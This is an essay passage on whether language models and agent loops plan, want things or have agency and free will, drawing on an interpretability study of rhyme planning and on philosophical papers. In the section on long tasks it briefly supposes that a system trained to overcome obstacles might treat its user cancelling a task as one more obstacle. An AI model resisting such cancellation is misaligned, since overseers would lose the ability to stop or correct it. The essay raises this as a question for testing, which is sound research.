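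To write something, a program runs the model, picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. People often say that the model is guessing the next word.

However, a list of probabilities is not a guess. Someone who says that the horse Ajax has a 40% chance of winning a race and Benji 38% has not yet said which they think will win. The program does select a word when it writes, but usually partly at random. It may pick a word with a probability of 3% about three times in a hundred, whereas a sensible person would not guess that a horse with a 3% chance will win.

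During training, a language model's guess at the next word can be more or less accurate because somebody has already written that word. When the model writes a new poem, there is no next word until the program selects one, so the guess can't be right or wrong.

If someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it writes "Sydney", the answer is wrong, but whether it was a guess depends on whether anything in the model corresponds to being unsure. The probabilities of the first word are not a reliable sign of such uncertainty. A model might divide them between "Canberra" and "The" because it could also begin "The capital is Canberra", with no uncertainty about the city. If it divides them between "Canberra" and "Sydney", it is more like a quiz contestant who wavers between Lisbon and Madrid.

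### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model that produces one word at a time could still prepare for later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested this with rhymes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued with a line about his hunger that ended in "rabbit". It could have done this without preparation, by starting the line in any suitable way and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

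The researchers found that the model's internal numbers represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. When they changed those numbers to suppress "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this did not rhyme. The rest of the line also changed to lead naturally to the new ending.

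As in the chess experiments, a representation of a later step influenced an earlier one, and changing the representation changed the output. The result covers only one fairly small model and plans a few words long, and the methods used reveal only part of what happens inside the model. Still, it shows that a model can produce words one at a time while preparing for a word further on.

The representation of "rabbit" guides the words that lead up to it, much as the idea of finding an adjective guides Peacocke's Mad Libs player. The player already has an aim, so this similarity alone doesn't show that the model meant to write about a rabbit. But it is harder to argue that the model differs from her in representing nothing beyond the next word.

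### Putting the model in a loop

When asked for a cinema ticket, a language model on its own can only write about buying one. Programmers can let it do more by running it in a loop.

1. A program gives the model the task and a list of tools it can use, such as a web search.
2. The model writes an answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If it has requested a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
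4. The program runs the model on the longer text, and continues in this way until the model reports that the task is finished.

The program may also save notes for later tasks. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes a system that has learned which films and times someone likes. When asked for a ticket, it checks the schedules and reviews and then buys one. Chai and Railton think a language model alone can act only in response to prompts.

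Having to wait for a prompt does not seem very important. A clerk at an information desk may say nothing until someone asks her a question, but answering it is still something she does. The loop matters more because it gives the system the results of its requests. If the film is sold out, this appears in the text, and the model can request a ticket for a later showing. The whole system can now adjust its actions to their results, although the network works exactly as it did before.

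This makes the whole loop a better candidate for an agent than the network inside it. Similarly, when an uninjured frog wipes its side, the frog is a more plausible agent than its spinal cord. But the loop is poor evidence for the reflex claim, because the same search result can lead to different requests depending on what happened earlier. Counting the whole record as the present stimulus would avoid this problem, but a person would then be reflexive too if we counted everything that had ever happened to her.

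### What competence at many tasks requires

Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned to predict its surroundings. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can involve many steps and can offer alternatives, such as one sequence of outcomes or another. If the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal in a wide range, an observer can work out from its choices roughly how likely each action is to lead to each result.

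In a simplified example, a robot faces a stiff drawer that opens on 70% of pulls. An observer who does not know this rate tells the robot to press a red or green button and then pull the drawer ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the drawer opens more than six times, or if it pressed green and the drawer opens six times or fewer. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a competent robot presses red. If the observer raises the limit from six to seven, the chance of exceeding it falls to 38%, so the robot presses green. From this switch, the observer can infer that the drawer opens on about seven pulls in ten. Longer series of pulls give a more precise estimate.

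The proof assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Real environments rarely meet all these conditions. The result also depends on goals with several steps, because an agent that only has to bring about immediate outcomes can do so without learning such a model.

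Even where the theorem applies, it concerns what someone could learn from the agent's choices, and reveals little about how the agent makes them. If a planner had filled in a lookup table for all the goals in question, an observer could learn just as much from the table, although the table does not represent possible outcomes when the robot uses it. So the theorem does not show that every competent agent plans. The experiments on chess and rhymes provide evidence about how the choices are made, because they changed what happened inside the networks.

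### Does success at long tasks mean wanting something?

Some AI safety researchers think that a system that succeeds at long tasks must want things, at least in a behavioural sense. Plans keep going wrong in a large and surprising world, so a system that reaches a distant goal must keep returning to it whatever gets in the way. These researchers call this persistence "wanting". Earlier language models were poor at long projects and did not seem to want anything, which the researchers saw as nearly the same fact.

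Critics reply that a system can be good at working out how to achieve something without wanting it. If someone asks how to achieve the opposite, it may work that out just as well. Similarly, a travel agent can plan a trip to Prague without wanting to go there. The other side can answer that she still wants something, such as her commission, and that a system that can answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have some goal too.

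The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not help this answer. Their agents pursue whatever goal they are given, so their competence shows that they can predict outcomes, but not that they prefer any of them. Chess programs are also a problem for the argument. A chess program can find a way to win against almost any reply, which looks like wanting to win, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. If persistence is what matters, we need to know which obstacles the system persists against.

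The loop provides a partial answer. The language model inside it can suggest a next step towards almost any goal, but the loop repeatedly prompts it for steps towards the same one. This makes it more natural to say that the whole system wants to get the ticket, although its user can change what it wants by changing the instructions.

When people want something, they often resist those who stand in the way. A system that keeps trying to get a ticket may want the ticket by definition, but that doesn't show it will resist anyone who cancels the task. Training a system to overcome obstacles might well teach it to treat its user's interference as another obstacle, but we need tests to find out whether it did.

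### Choice and control

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that an AI system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, can choose between alternatives, and has causal control over what it does. List holds that we should accept that a system meets these conditions if we can't explain its behaviour well without assuming so.

List thinks the fixed calculations inside a computer do not rule this out. A description of a system's beliefs and goals leaves out most details of its calculations, so several actions may be possible given that description even though the details allow only one. He thinks the same is true of people and their brains.

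List explains causal control with the example of raising an arm to vote. The voter's intention controls the movement if the arm would not go up without the intention, and would still go up with it in similar circumstances. The rhyme experiment tested something like this. Removing the representation of "rabbit" stopped the line from ending in "rabbit", and adding the representation of "green" made it end in "green", so these representations affected what the model wrote. It is less clear that a representation of a rhyme is an intention, but experimenters can at least investigate List's condition.

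List does not want to attribute free will to thermostats or simple chess computers, because we can explain them just as well without supposing that they make choices. He allows that a system may be different if it is so complex that we cannot explain it without supposing this. But if our need for that explanation is what gives the system free will, a network could lose its free will when researchers discovered a simpler explanation, which would be odd. List can avoid this with a reading he mentions, which treats a good explanation as evidence of a capacity that the system really has, but then we need to know more about the capacity.

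van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, starts from a narrower concept of an agent. She objects to a definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders under which an earthquake is an agent because it changes its surroundings. Following Steward, she says that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It behaves in fairly stable ways, which depend on what kind of thing it is, its history and its environment, but it can always depart from them.

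van Lier leaves open whether language models meet this standard. One could say that their probabilities provide the stable pattern and that the random selection of words lets them depart from it. But a random number does not make the next word up to the model, any more than random tumbling makes a bacterium's route up to the bacterium. She also asks whether a model can choose not to respond. A model can write that it refuses to answer, though it cannot refuse to process the question. People cannot usually help understanding a question they hear either, so this seems a poor reason to treat the two differently.

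### Who decides what counts as an agent?

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the other authors' premise that agency is a property an individual system has to a greater or lesser degree. On their view, people attribute agency to one another and to other things depending on whether they hold them accountable. They ask whether users would really blame a language model for a failure, expect it to answer for what it did, or feel obliged to return its gift. Since these ideas mostly sound absurd, they conclude that there is little agency despite all the talk of AI agents.

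They have a good practical reason for concern, since a company that says its "agent" made a mistake may be trying to shift the blame to its product. But something can act whether or not anyone attributes agency to it, as a spider does when it walks, and it can act without being responsible, as a dog does when it bites the postman. A system could buy the wrong ticket while the company that sold the system remained responsible for the mistake.

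Chai and Railton take nearly the opposite approach. They describe agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, expecting results, making decisions, planning, learning and working independently. At the lowest level, a system only has a disposition to give one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, as a nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch does. They do not think this amounts to much agency. They say a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle is an agent with a fairly low profile, as is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room.

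If even the light switch has minimal agency, the reflex claim is true, but only because "agency" means so little at that level. The profile is more useful for comparing systems. If two people agree that a ticket-buying system plans, learns a user's preferences and depends on the user for its goals, but only one of them calls it an agent, they disagree mainly about the word.

Whether Leela's network looks ahead is a factual question, and Jenner and colleagues could have been wrong about it. Their evidence would have been much weaker if replacing the numbers for the square h4 had made no more difference than replacing those for any other square. Whether a language model prepares for a rhyme, and whether a system carries on after its user cancels a task, are also factual questions. Whether a system's persistence should count as wanting depends partly on what "wanting" means. Similarly, List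 and someone who thinks that free will requires more than his three conditions disagree partly about what "free will" means.

The dispute with Timaite and Castelle involves both. Researchers can find out when people hold a chatbot accountable, and the answer may differ between countries or courtrooms. But people in those places could agree completely about what the chatbot did, so knowing whom they blame would not tell us whether it acted.
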